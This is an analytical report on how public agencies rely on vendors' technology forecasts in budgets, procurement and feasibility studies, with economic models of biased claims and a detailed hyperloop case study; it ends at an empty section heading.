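# How public agencies use vendor capability forecasts in planning, and what goes wrong

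## What a vendor forecast is and where public plans use one

Public agencies decide years in advance what to build, buy or require. When a decision depends on a new technology, much of what the agency knows about that technology comes from the companies that hope to sell it. The European Union's long-term budget shows how far ahead public bodies plan. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed nearly €2 trillion of spending for 2028 to 2034. Heads of government met in November 2026 to discuss a version capped at €1.58 trillion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders weigh smaller long-term budget, Ukraine funding at Brussels summit* (2026). The EU will spend the last of that money more than nine years after the Commission's proposal.

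Few officials can predict from their own knowledge what a new machine or program will do nine years from now. Dan Gordon, then head of US federal procurement policy, told reporters that industry is often the best source on new technologies, and that agencies that do not listen to it lose that knowledge or write faulty contracts (Meg Beasley, Federal News Network). The National Academies' *Practices for Transportation Agency Procurement and Management of Advanced Technologies* (2025) reports, based on interviews with 15 technology vendors, that state transport departments commonly do their market research through vendors' websites, brochures and online demonstrations. Wording from the brochures can end up in the call for tenders. The vendors said that competitors tend to recognise it and may conclude that one company has an advantage.

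### The four kinds of forecast

A *vendor capability forecast* is a statement about what a technology will do, by when, or at what cost, made by a company with a commercial interest in that technology. "Vendor" covers developers, producers and suppliers, including firms with nothing on the market yet. A data-centre developer that tells a utility how much power it will need also counts as a vendor, because it has a financial interest in the answer.

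These forecasts come in four kinds. A date forecast gives the year a capability will be available. A performance forecast gives its speed, accuracy or output. A cost forecast covers the technology's price and the savings it will bring the buyer, which are often larger and less certain than the price. An uptake forecast estimates how many people or firms will use the technology and how fast they will adopt it. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) includes timing, performance and rate of diffusion in its definition of technology forecasting, but omits cost, which may be the figure that matters most to a budget office.

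A proposal usually contains several kinds of forecast. The promoters of hyperloop (passenger pods in low-pressure tubes), for example, gave a speed and a construction cost in the same document. Each kind deserves a separate check, because a company knows some better than others. Its engineers can measure performance on a test track, but uptake depends on customers, regulators and competitors, and the company may know little more about those than the agency does. For self-driving cars, the National Academies' *Developing a Guide for Incorporating Uncertainty into Long-Range Transportation Planning* (2026) lists adoption timelines, safety, congestion and land development as separate uncertainties for planners. Automated cars may be able to fit more traffic on a road by following each other more closely, but less so while they share it with ordinary cars. Planners therefore can't work out how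 much road to build from the launch date alone.

A vendor's forecast can be biased even when the vendor is honest. The National Research Council says to expect bias whenever data come from a source with an interest in how others will interpret them, and it advises forecasters to find out how the data were produced.

### The public decisions that need them

In this report, a *commitment* is a public decision that is hard to reverse, such as a contract, a construction project, a quota, a budget line, or a law. A decision's time horizon doesn't determine how hard it is to reverse, and the documents with the longest horizons are sometimes the easiest to change.

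Long-range transport plans are the clearest example. In US cities, a regional body called a *metropolitan planning organization* (MPO) must adopt such a plan before the region can receive federal transport money. According to the Federal Transit Administration's page *Metropolitan Transportation Plan (MTP)*, the plan must cover at least 20 years and stay within the funds the region can reasonably expect. Federal planning rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) require the MPO to update the plan every five years, or every four in areas with a record of poor air quality, and allow revisions at any time in between. Cost estimates beyond the tenth year can be broad ranges. The transportation improvement program, which lists projects for the next four years, is firmer. So a wrong guess about self-driving cars in year 18 of the plan is easy to correct, as long as nobody has started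 building anything based on it. The rules also require the MPO to use the latest estimates of population, land use, travel, employment, congestion and economic activity at each update. That list does not include technology, and according to the National Academies' 2026 guide, planners have limited tools for dealing with uncertainty.

A feasibility study comes earlier in a project. Engineers and economists work out whether a scheme is technically possible and roughly what it would cost. They often also calculate a *benefit-cost ratio*, which is the expected benefits divided by the expected costs, with both converted to present value by reducing each sum more the further in the future it falls. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) requires applicants for the US government's INFRA grants, which pay for large freight and highway projects, to use a discount rate of 7% a year. *The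 Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, sets the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years.

The USDOT guidance includes a hypothetical $50 million project in which a railway improves two miles of track and separates the line from a road at a crossing where seven people died in ten years. In the calculation, avoided deaths are worth $9.59 million a year and shorter waits for drivers about $0.4 million. Construction takes place in 2027 and the benefits run from 2028 to 2037. Discounted to 2024, the cost is $40.8 million and the benefits total $57.3 million, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 1.40. The department's top rating requires at least 2.0. British officials are instructed not to pass or fail a proposal on its ratio, since some benefits have no price. In both countries the ratio depends on forecasts, above all of how many people will use what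 the agency builds. USDOT recommends counting at most 20 years of benefits for projects that add capacity, and advises against going beyond 30 years of operation for any project. An agency can shelve a study at little cost, but abandoning a tunnel or bridge that a favourable study helped to fund costs much more.

Procurement works on shorter timescales. A contract for a large computer system commonly runs for several years, with a schedule that fixes when each site will receive it. The date and performance forecasts become terms of the contract, and cancelling it costs money. *The Green Book* counts cancellation charges as contingent liabilities, which are costs that fall due only if some event occurs, and officials must include them in the appraisal. The agency also has to pay to keep the old system running until it is replaced. In the procurement guide, the National Academies found that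 state transport departments face a further difficulty because their traditional methods focus on individual purchases and neglect long-term goals.

A regulatory quota obliges private firms to buy or sell a set amount of something, so the government needs to know in advance how much producers can make. The US Renewable Fuel Standard is the main example. Laws of 2005 and 2007 required 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2006, rising to 36 billion in 2022, so Congress set volumes in statute up to 15 years ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026) records that the country missed the statutory total every year from 2014 to 2022, for a variety of reasons, possibly including overestimated production. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now sets the volumes, and over a much shorter period. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026),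 a rule published on 1 April 2026, covers 2026 and 2027. It also waives part of the 2025 requirement for cellulosic biofuel, which is made from plant fibre such as stalks and wood, though 2025 had already ended.

Grid planners find it harder to change their decisions later. They decide which power stations and transmission lines a region needs using a load forecast, which is an estimate of future electricity demand, commonly for the next ten to twenty years. Power stations and lines take years to build and last for decades. If a data centre never opens, somebody still has to pay for the line built to serve it, quite possibly the other customers.

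Multi-year budgets are hard to change mainly for political reasons. According to a guide to the negotiations by EBD (2025), the German branch of the European Movement, all the governments in the European Council must approve the EU's seven-year budget, and member states must then ratify the decision on where the money comes from. The Council of the EU's *EU long-term budget* called for agreement before the end of 2026 and legislation in 2027. The November summit ended without a deal, according to Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026). Once 27 governments have agreed on a figure, they will not want to reopen it just because a technology is running late or early. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has already used a forecast date for AI in a speech about the budget.

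Any of these decisions is less risky if the agency ties it to a *trigger*, an observable event, fixed in advance, that starts or stops a public commitment. For example, a city might release construction money only once a vehicle has carried paying passengers for a year without a safety driver. For projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, *The Green Book* recommends a related technique, real options analysis, in which the designers build in choices that officials can make later, when they know more. The method usually requires probabilities for the different outcomes, and *The Green Book* warns that these can make the result look more precise than it is.

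### Four ways to be wrong

Forecasts can fail in different ways, which call for different remedies. The technology may never arrive. It may arrive late, and the *slip* is the time between the forecast date and the actual arrival date. Or it may arrive on time and work as described but not bring the promised benefit, for example because staff find it slow to use or because the savings go to somebody else's budget.

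Suppose the $50 million for the railway crossing had instead gone to a vendor's untried system with the same promised benefits and the same final year of 2037. If the system never works, the agency loses $40.8 million in present value. If it starts two years late, the benefit-cost ratio falls from 1.40 to 1.04, so the benefits still slightly exceed the costs. A third year of delay lowers the ratio to 0.88. If the system starts on time, a 29% shortfall in benefits is enough to bring them below the costs.

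*Optimism bias* is the measured tendency of forecasts to overstate benefits and understate costs and timescales. *The Green Book* requires officials to correct for it in their own estimates by raising costs, lengthening timetables and lowering expected benefits, using percentages that should come from their organisation's past errors. There is no obvious obstacle to adjusting a vendor's figures in the same way. But the definition covers only cost, duration and benefit, and leaves out projects that never materialise. That may be reasonable for roads and hospitals, most of which eventually open. For new technology, an agency also needs the *realization rate*, the share of what companies forecast or requested that materialised. If developers ask a utility for 10 gigawatts and 4 gigawatts of demand appear, the rate is 40%.

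An agency can also make the opposite error and ignore a forecast that proves right. In the crossing example, an agency that turns down a system that would have worked gives up $16.5 million in net benefits. That is less than the $40.8 million at stake if the system fails, but ignoring the forecast could easily be the worse error in other cases, such as when a regulator has no rules ready for a dangerous product that arrives on the date its makers gave. An agency that disbelieved every vendor would avoid the other three errors but make this one whenever a vendor was right. The National Research Council calls a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without a forecast. By that standard, even an inaccurate forecast can be worth having.

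### Choosing the cases

Most of the evidence comes from six cases: hyperloop, self-driving vehicles, electronic health records, cellulosic biofuel, data-centre power demand and frontier AI. In each case, vendor forecasts played a part in a different kind of public decision, and outsiders can compare dated statements with later events. The comparison is incomplete for frontier AI because some of the dates have not yet passed.

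These six cases are not a random sample. A failed programme attracts auditors, hearings and lawsuits, which produce thousands of documents, while a system that arrived on time and worked may leave only a few. Correct forecasts that an agency ignored are even harder to find, since few offices keep records of what they did not buy. The share of failures among the six therefore does not show how often vendor forecasts fail in general. The cases are better evidence of how forecasts get into plans and what happens when they are wrong.

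To estimate a failure rate, one needs a *reference class*, a set of past forecasts similar enough to the present one that their outcomes can guide how to correct it. The set must include forecasts that came true as well as those that failed. *The Green Book* describes a simple version for construction costs. The official collects comparable roads, sorts them by cost and finds the 90th percentile, the figure that only one such road in ten exceeds. This is easier for roads, which are plentiful and fairly alike, than for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which most people mean AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Companies define AGI differently, so two forecasts of it may not be about the same event, and nobody has a list of earlier arrivals to sort. A reference class for AGI therefore has to use forecasts about other things, and people can reasonably disagree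 over which ones belong.

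## Why vendor forecasts err, and why agencies accept them

People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they have nothing to sell. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. People trust that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 Canadian psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would submit it. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, not counting four who still had not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had called most likely, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

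Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) traces such errors to the *inside view*, in which people predict from the plan in front of them and neglect how similar plans turned out. In the best-known example, Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education in the 1970s. After a year, the members wrote down how much longer they needed, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years, and by then the ministry had lost interest and never used it. Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and one story proves little. But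 it shows how an expert can know the relevant history and leave it out of a forecast, as a vendor's engineers could easily do too.

Honest optimism may be fairly easy to correct. In a later experiment by Buehler and colleagues, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the new prediction.

### Deliberate misstatement

*Strategic misrepresentation* means distorting a figure on purpose, usually to get a project approved. The main evidence comes from transport. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final cost of 258 projects, worth $90 billion, with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. The final cost was higher in 86% of them. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and estimates had not improved in 70 years.

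Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue by elimination that forecasters lie. Bad data or bad luck would make some estimates too high and others too low, and better methods would shrink the errors over time. If the cause were optimism, they say, a whole profession would have learned from its mistakes within 70 years. They conclude that strong incentives to underestimate costs are the best explanation. They also cite interviews in which American planners told the researcher Martin Wachs that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimate and raised its passenger forecast to please a local politician.

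The part of the argument about learning is weak. Students surveyed by Buehler and colleagues said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected. In the experiments, students blamed their past delays on one-off outside events, and people who explain failures this way may never learn from them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge they have not given final proof, and they had too few private projects to tell whether companies do better or worse than public bodies.

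In a later overview, *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), Flyvbjerg expects optimism to dominate in small projects. In large projects that have top management's attention, he expects political distortion to dominate, with some optimism as well. Most of the agency commitments discussed here are large. In *Delusions of Success* (2003), replying to Lovallo and Kahneman, Flyvbjerg pointed out that deliberate distortion is harder to fix than optimism. Reminding forecasters of past delays helps those who neglected them, but those who skewed the figures on purpose already knew about the delays.

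### Choosing the most optimistic bidder

An agency can get a biased forecast even if every vendor is honest and right on average. Suppose a computer system will take five years to deliver, and each vendor's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between three and seven years. If the agency picks the shortest of three estimates, it will plan for four years on average. With nine bidders, it will plan for an average of 3.4. More competition may get the agency a better price, but it makes the winning date less reliable.

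This is the *winner's curse*, which three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described in 1971 to explain poor returns on drilling rights. Thaler (1988) reviews the evidence in *The Winner's Curse*. In one experiment, business students bid for jars that each held $8 worth of coins or other small objects. Their average guess of a jar's value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

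Bidders can avoid the winner's curse by adjusting their bids to reflect that winning suggests they were too hopeful, but they find this hard in practice. In laboratory auctions where the lowest bid won, construction managers who bid that way for a living did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers relied on rules of thumb from their trade that did not carry over to an unfamiliar setting. A vendor bidding to supply a new technology is also in an unfamiliar setting.

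The evidence from real auctions is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico found that 62% were dry and 22% were profitable. Another, with different assumptions about prices and interest, found that the firms made money overall but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

### What a self-interested claim can tell an agency

An agency that knows all this might add a year to any date a vendor gives. A vendor that expects this can take off another year, and the agency then has to add two. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses this sort of reasoning to show why precise claims lose their meaning when the speaker gains from exaggeration and faces no penalty for it. Vague claims can still carry information. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the better-informed side in effect reveals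 only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

Suppose a vendor knows exactly when its technology will be ready, but the agency considers every date in the next ten years equally likely. The agency wants to plan for the true date, while the vendor wants it to plan for one year earlier, which would bring orders forward. The vendor doesn't want the agency to plan for an even earlier date, because a customer who prepares far too soon may cancel. Each side is worse off the further the plan is from the date it prefers.

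At most two messages can then be believable, "within seven years" and "later than that". The agency plans for the midpoint of whichever range it hears, which is 3.5 years from now for the first message and 8.5 for the second. A vendor whose product is eight years away would like the agency to plan for year seven. Telling the truth gets it a plan 1.5 years later than it wants, but lying gets it one 3.5 years too early, so it tells the truth because the only lie available is too big. The dividing line falls at seven years because a vendor exactly that far away wants a plan for year six, halfway between 3.5 and 8.5, and has no reason to prefer either message.

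The vendor can convey more when its interests are closer to the agency's. If it wants the plan only half a year early, it can credibly distinguish three ranges, divided at about 5.3 and 8.7 years. If it wants the plan two and a half years early or more, nothing it says is believable. Farrell and Rabin describe the extreme case, a job applicant who wants the harder, better-paid job whatever her ability. She would claim to be able whether or not she was, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. A start-up that will go bankrupt without a contract is in much the same position.

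In the two-message example, bad news is also more informative than good news, because "later" narrows the date to a three-year range, while "within seven years" leaves a seven-year range. An agency should therefore take a vendor's admission of delay more seriously than its original promise. However, the model's assumption that the vendor knows the true date is generous.

Companies usually make their forecasts in public, where investors hear them too. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest with the first. Suppose a vendor is running late. It would gain 2 units by admitting this to the agency alone, because the contract penalises missed deadlines, and lose 5 by admitting it to investors alone. If the vendor must tell both the same thing, it would lose 3 by admitting the delay, so it keeps quiet.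 If a heavier penalty raises the gain from 2 to 6, the vendor benefits from admitting the delay, and investors learn the truth as well.

Forecasts written for investors can still be wrong. When Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel tunnel, sold shares in 1987, it told investors in its prospectus that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the tunnel cost about twice the forecast.

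### Penalties, deposits and evidence

A claim is more informative when exaggeration is penalized. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a speaker who faces a larger penalty for a bigger lie, perhaps because an auditor may find it. Nearly everyone still exaggerates, but the listener knows this and adjusts the claims downward. An honest vendor would suffer, because the agency would adjust its claim downward too. The agency can work out the truth behind modest claims, but the boldest ones cluster at the top of the scale, where it cannot tell a superb product from a merely good one. Exaggeration shrinks as penalties rise.

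Deposits and binding contracts work in a similar way. Developers had shown interest in more than 30,000 megawatts of data-centre supply from AEP Ohio, an electricity company. In July 2025 the state's utility regulator ordered special terms for data centres (PUCO, 2025). New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that developers asked for about 13,000 megawatts once they had to pay a fee and file a formal request. The contracts then required them to pay for up to 85% of the capacity they reserved, even if they didn't use it, as the law firm Vorys explains. About 5,700 megawatts remained. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues the company had inflated the first figure. Whether or not it had, the later figure is a better guide to demand. But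 a financial test also favours rich applicants, and some of the developers who dropped out may have had serious plans but too little cash.

Evidence an agency can check is useful even if the vendor chooses what to show. In the older theories of disclosure that Kartik builds on, a vendor can withhold results but cannot falsify them. A vendor with good results has reason to publish them, so buyers assume the worst of one that stays silent. An agency can therefore ask all bidders for the same test records and treat a refusal as a sign of poor results.

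### Why agencies accept the figures

Many agencies lack the staff to question a forecast. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied how the competence of US federal buying offices affects their contracts. The data covered service and construction contracts worth over $25,000 from 2010 to 2015, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU. Competent offices may get the hardest contracts, which would hide their advantage, so the researchers looked at changes in competence caused by the deaths of certain employees, which were unrelated to the contracts. More competent offices had fewer delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. Those offices may have recognized unrealistic promises, or they may have managed the work better.

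Other agencies have reasons not to question forecasts. American cities compete for a limited pot of federal transit grants, so a city with an honest estimate can lose to one with a flattering estimate. States receive most highway money by formula, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that this is one reason road estimates are more accurate than rail estimates. A region that wants to be the first to host a new technology probably feels a similar pressure, since a company that faces awkward questions there can go elsewhere.

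Officials also risk little by accepting a distant date. The penalties for excessive optimism are generally insignificant, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, while the incentive to publish hopeful figures is strong. A politician who announces a new transport system for 2040 gets the credit now and will probably have left office before anyone can check the forecast.

Outside advice doesn't always help. Engineering and construction firms earn money when a project goes ahead, so a consultant who hopes to win the design contract has a reason to approve the project's forecast. Research funding raises the same concern. Companies that sold electronic health records helped pay for a well-known estimate by RAND, a research institute, of how much the records would save.

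Some of the forecasters Wachs interviewed defended low estimates as a way to save public money, because a contractor who knows of a large budget will spend it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that underestimating the cost inflates the benefit-cost ratio, so the government may build the wrong project.

### Forecasts that come true in name only

After the original plan, Los Angeles added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences to its Blue Line light railway at substantial cost. Promoters argue that comparing the final cost with the first estimate is unfair in such cases because the city ended up with a different project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that promoters routinely leave out safety and environmental work at the start to make projects look cheap, then add it gradually. The researchers measure every project against the estimate that decision makers had when they chose to build.

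Technology forecasts need the same rule, because a vendor can meet its deadline by delivering less. Suppose a company promises driverless buses by 2028 but delivers buses with an attendant on board, ready to brake. The company can call the forecast a success, while the city, which had counted on saving drivers' wages, gets almost none of those savings. To prevent this, the agency has to write down what counts as delivery before it commits, and have someone other than the vendor decide whether it has happened. OpenAI, for example, has judged for itself whether it had met one of its own goals. Changing a definition can still be legitimate, as with the Blue Line, where the changes made the line safer.

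### Whether a biased forecast is still useful

Vendors know things about their products that no outsider does, so an agency may lose useful information by ignoring their forecasts. The thesis study supports this. The students' predictions were far too early, but those who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding three weeks to every prediction would have removed nearly all of the average error. The transport estimates are also informative, since a road that costs 20% more than its $100 million estimate is still much closer to $100 million than to $1 billion. Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise the public not to trust promoters' estimates, which is sound if it means not taking them at face value, but the estimates are still useful.

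The students, however, were only weeks from finishing and had no reason to mislead anyone, while a vendor forecasting ten years ahead knows less and has more at stake. The vendor's private knowledge may also not cover the things that cause delays. Kahneman's team knew its own chapters well, but divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies delayed the book.

An agency that replaces the vendor's date with a gloomier guess risks guessing too late, as observers did when Buehler and colleagues asked them to predict when other people would finish. Asking the vendor for a worst case doesn't help much either. The students' pessimistic dates were less biased than their best estimates but no more accurate, missing by an average of 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates. An agency is better off collecting the vendor's earlier forecasts and checking how they turned out,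 which is also the first step in formal correction methods.

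## Feasibility studies built on the vendor's own specifications: hyperloop

A hyperloop is a proposed transport system in which magnets hold capsules above a track inside a tube and an electric motor drives them. Pumps remove most of the air from the tube to reduce drag, so the capsules could in theory exceed 700 mph, faster than an airliner.

Elon Musk popularized the hyperloop idea in 2013. By 2018 two Californian companies, Hyperloop Transportation Technologies (HyperloopTT) and Virgin Hyperloop One, were working with American regions on possible routes, though neither had carried a passenger.

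### From specifications to a benefit-cost ratio

The *Great Lakes Hyperloop Feasibility Study* (NOACA, HyperloopTT and TEMS, 2020) is the most detailed public study. The Northeast Ohio Areawide Coordinating Agency (NOACA), the Cleveland area's metropolitan planning organization, formed a partnership with HyperloopTT in February 2018 to examine a line from Cleveland to Chicago. The two split the $1.2 million cost equally, and the consultancy TEMS did the economic analysis. They announced the results in December 2019 and completed the final version in 2020.

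HyperloopTT supplied the technical specifications for a second-generation system that it was still developing, with a tube 4 metres wide and a top speed of 760 mph. At an acceleration comfortable for passengers, a capsule would need 45 miles to reach that speed. The company could test every feature of the system except speed in its 320-metre test tube in Toulouse, France.

Most of the benefits depended on the speed. At that speed, the journey from Cleveland to Chicago would take 40 minutes. TEMS put this time into a model that compares the time and money people spend on each way of travelling. For a route extended to Pittsburgh, the model predicted 13.7 million passengers in 2030. TEMS then put a money value on the time they would save. Nobody had surveyed hyperloop passengers, so TEMS assumed they would value their time as air travellers do. Gains to passengers, mainly from saved time, made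 up $41 billion of the $71 billion in total benefits.

TEMS relied less on the vendor for operating costs and magnetic drag. It estimated the costs from public sources, and HyperloopTT agreed that the estimates were reasonable. For drag, it followed a federal study's advice to use a figure ten times worse than the technology might achieve.

Finally, TEMS applied the standard federal method for grant applications, with discount rates of 3% and 7%. These are the results for the best-performing route, which follows existing toll roads for much of the way:

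| Version of the line | Construction cost (billions of 2018 dollars) | Ratio at 3% | Ratio at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland to Chicago, non-stop | 16.9 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| With stops at Toledo and South Bend | 17.4 | 1.49 | 0.91 |
| Extended east to Youngstown | 22.1 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| Extended east to Pittsburgh | 25.9 | 2.15 | 1.34 |

The line the partners first set out to study therefore fails at 7%, even if the technology works perfectly. They added Pittsburgh in June 2019, a year into the work, and only the versions that reach it pass. There are good reasons to serve a large city, and the extra passengers would fill capacity the shorter line leaves idle. But picking the best of several estimates risks picking one that is too optimistic, a problem known as the winner's curse.

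The study's conclusions give the capital cost as $33 billion, but its tables show that this figure combines $23.5 billion of capital costs with $9.6 billion of operating costs over three decades, both discounted at 3%. The difference matters to an agency estimating what it would lose if the system failed.

### What the ratio leaves out

TEMS assumed a 30% margin of error and treated cost overruns and underruns as equally likely. Past projects give little support for treating them as equally likely. If the hyperloop's capital cost rose by 45%, the average overrun that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found for rail, the benefit-cost ratio would fall to 0.99 at a 7% discount rate and 1.64 at 3%. The estimate already included a 30% contingency, which might absorb part of an overrun, but builders have far more experience with railways than with hyperloops.

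The study's conclusions also state that 12 million people would use the line in 2020, rising to 17 million in 2050, although no line could have existed in 2020. The error doesn't affect the ratio, because the 2020 figure is a starting point for the demand model and the economic calculation assumes construction from 2024 to 2028 and opening in 2029. But it could easily mislead a reader who turned straight to the conclusions.

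The largest omission is the chance that the technology would not work. NOACA did arrange a peer review by academics, most of them specialists in transport and urban planning. But TEMS's *Great Lakes Hyperloop Feasibility Report* (2020) explains that the panel took the technology's capabilities as given and did not review them in detail. When the panel asked for the critical risks, TEMS listed economic growth, energy prices, road congestion, driverless cars and several others, but not technical failure. Risk analysis was outside the scope of the work. The panel found no "fatal flaw", but it had not closely reviewed the technology, where one was most likely.

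An agency can add the missing step with the study's own figures. Let *p* be the probability that the system works as specified, *B* the total benefits and *C* the total costs. If the agency pays every cost regardless and gets the benefits only if the system works, it breaks even when

*p* × *B* = *C*, so *p* = *C*/*B*, which is 1 divided by the benefit-cost ratio.

That gives 1/2.15, or 47%, at the 3% discount rate and 1/1.34, or 75%, at 7%. The formula slightly overstates the break-even probability, because nobody would pay to operate a system that didn't work. If failure costs only the capital, the agency breaks even when *p* × (benefits − operating costs) equals the capital cost. With amounts in billions of dollars, *p* is then 23.5/(71.4 − 9.6), or 38%, at 3% and 20.9/(34.7 − 4.8), or 70%, at 7%.

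At the 7% rate, officials needed to be at least 70% confident in a system that its makers had never run at speed. If they thought the chance of success was one in five, the expected loss would be about $11 billion at 3% and $15 billion at 7%. TEMS argued that the 7% rate is punitive, and the British Treasury's 3.5% would put the break-even point closer to 38%. The calculation also ignores the benefits of a system that worked at only half the promised speed. But even 38% is a high threshold for an untested machine, and readers could not tell from the ratio of 2.15 that there was a threshold to meet.

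### How the result became "independent"

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) added the study to a public database in the month it was released. USDOT's entry, *Independent study shows a Great Lakes Hyperloop system would be both feasible* (2019), gives a ratio of 2.20 for a variant through Pittsburgh's airport. According to its text, HyperloopTT was a partner in the study and contributed technical specifications. TEMS ran the demand model and the economic calculation, so the word "independent" has some basis, but an official who saw only the title would think that an outsider had checked the technology.

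Other summaries also left out the qualifications. In The Construction Index's *US study backs hyperloop plan*, HyperloopTT's chief executive said that the study confirmed his system was faster than the alternatives, although the speed was one of the study's assumptions. An outreach document by HyperloopTT, NOACA and TEMS said that a positive cost-benefit result meant the line would operate at a profit. A benefit-cost ratio includes benefits that bring in no revenue, such as cleaner air, so a positive result doesn't by itself show that a line will be profitable. TEMS forecast an operating profit in a separate calculation.

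Outsiders had trouble checking the work. Planetizen's *About that Hyperloop report…* summarises criticism by the journalist Aaron Gordon, who found that the study referred readers to a methods appendix that NOACA had not published. TEMS told the peer reviewers that the year-by-year cash flows were proprietary.

All of this could happen without strategic misrepresentation. The full study states who paid for it, who supplied the specifications and that the technology was unfinished, but people who repeated the ratio left those facts out.

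### Missouri and Maharashtra

In Missouri, there was even less to check. In October 2018 the engineering company Black & Veatch finished a study of a line between Kansas City and St. Louis for Virgin Hyperloop One and a coalition that included the state transport department. Virgin Hyperloop One's *Black Veatch Announces Results of First Ever Feasibility Study of a Hyperloop* (2018) called the report independent and said it confirmed that the technology was commercially viable. But Barker (2018) reported in *Virgin Hyperloop One says St. Louis-KC high-speed connection would be a bargain* that the sponsors did not release the study when they announced it. Virgin Hyperloop One said it feared theft of its intellectual property.

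The speaker of Missouri's House of Representatives then set up a panel of lawmakers, officials and business people, which reported in October 2019 that the line would cost $7.3 billion to $10.4 billion. According to HEC Media's *State Panel’s Report on Hyperloop Advocates Missouri as Location for National Certification*, a panel member named Smith gave a seven-year timetable for commercial routes, which would have meant 2026.

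The panel was more open about the risk of failure than the Great Lakes team. The Missouri Times' *Hyperloop could have significant impact in Missouri if its the first* reports that the panel's key risks included regulators refusing to certify the system as safe and the line needing permanent subsidy. The panel also listed the risk that another state would be first, and warned that there would be "no prize for second place". Fear of losing that race gives a state a reason to commit before the evidence is available.

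Its main recommendation was still sensible. It proposed a test track of 10 to 12 miles, costing $300 million to $500 million, where capsules could reach full speed and federal regulators could inspect them. At the time, according to Missourinet's *Task force hyperloop would fuel economy by billions make 17k jobs* (2019), Virgin Hyperloop One's test pod had reached 245 mph, while promoters spoke of 670 mph.

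Building a test track first would have put much less money at risk, because the track would have cost roughly 3% to 7% as much as the full line. Suppose the Great Lakes partners had spent 5% of their capital on a test and stopped if it failed. Ignoring any delay from testing, the project would have broken even with a 3% chance of success at the lower discount rate and a 10% chance at the higher one, compared with 38% and 70% if they had committed to the full line at once. Building in stages could therefore have been a reasonable bet. Missouri never got its test track. In 2020 Virgin Hyperloop chose West Virginia for its certification centre, which it never built.

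The Indian state of Maharashtra went further than the American regions. In the summer of 2019 it declared a proposed hyperloop between Pune and Mumbai a public infrastructure project, and approved Virgin Hyperloop One and its main investor, the Dubai ports company DP World, as the project's proponents. Missouri's panel cited a news article about the decision in its report three months later. Maharashtra elected a new government that autumn. In January 2020 the deputy chief minister, Ajit Pawar, halted the project, saying the state could not afford to experiment with something nobody had built, but could reconsider if it succeeded abroad. Because construction had not begun, the state could withdraw at little cost.

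### What became of the companies

Virgin Hyperloop dropped its plans to carry passengers in early 2022 and laid off about half its staff to concentrate on freight. When Cleveland Scene asked about this at the time, HyperloopTT's chief executive said his company expected to announce the next steps for the Great Lakes line that year. Virgin Hyperloop, which had gone back to the name Hyperloop One, closed in December 2023 after raising more than $400 million from investors without winning a contract to build a working line.

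In June 2026 HyperloopTT still described the next steps for the Great Lakes line, including environmental and station studies, as "currently planned to begin in 2023". The feasibility study allowed six years for design and construction, so a start in 2027 would mean opening in 2033 at the earliest, at least four years later than planned. The environmental review has to come before design and construction.

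Other developers are still working on hyperloop, and some governments remain interested. The Dutch company Hardt has a 420-metre test centre in Veendam. IO+'s *Hardt Hyperloop makes a comeback with a multi-million investment* (2026) reports that Hardt raised several million euros in November, after a company in its group went bankrupt earlier in the year. Germany's research minister, Dorothee Bär, intends to provide €100 million for a national hyperloop reference project. Airbus, the construction company Hochtief and others have formed a consortium to commercialise the technology, according to Eurailpress' *Airbus, Hochtief und andere gründen Mode5-Konsortium*.

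Musk is also still making forecasts. Lambert's *Musk pitches 200-mph Austin-San Antonio ‘Hyperloop’ tunnel, again* (2026) reports that Musk has promised a link between the two Texan cities and has made similar promises for a decade. The tunnel would be called a hyperloop, but it would run at about a quarter of the speed in the Great Lakes specifications, which is about as fast as the fastest trains in China and France already run.

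### What the public lost

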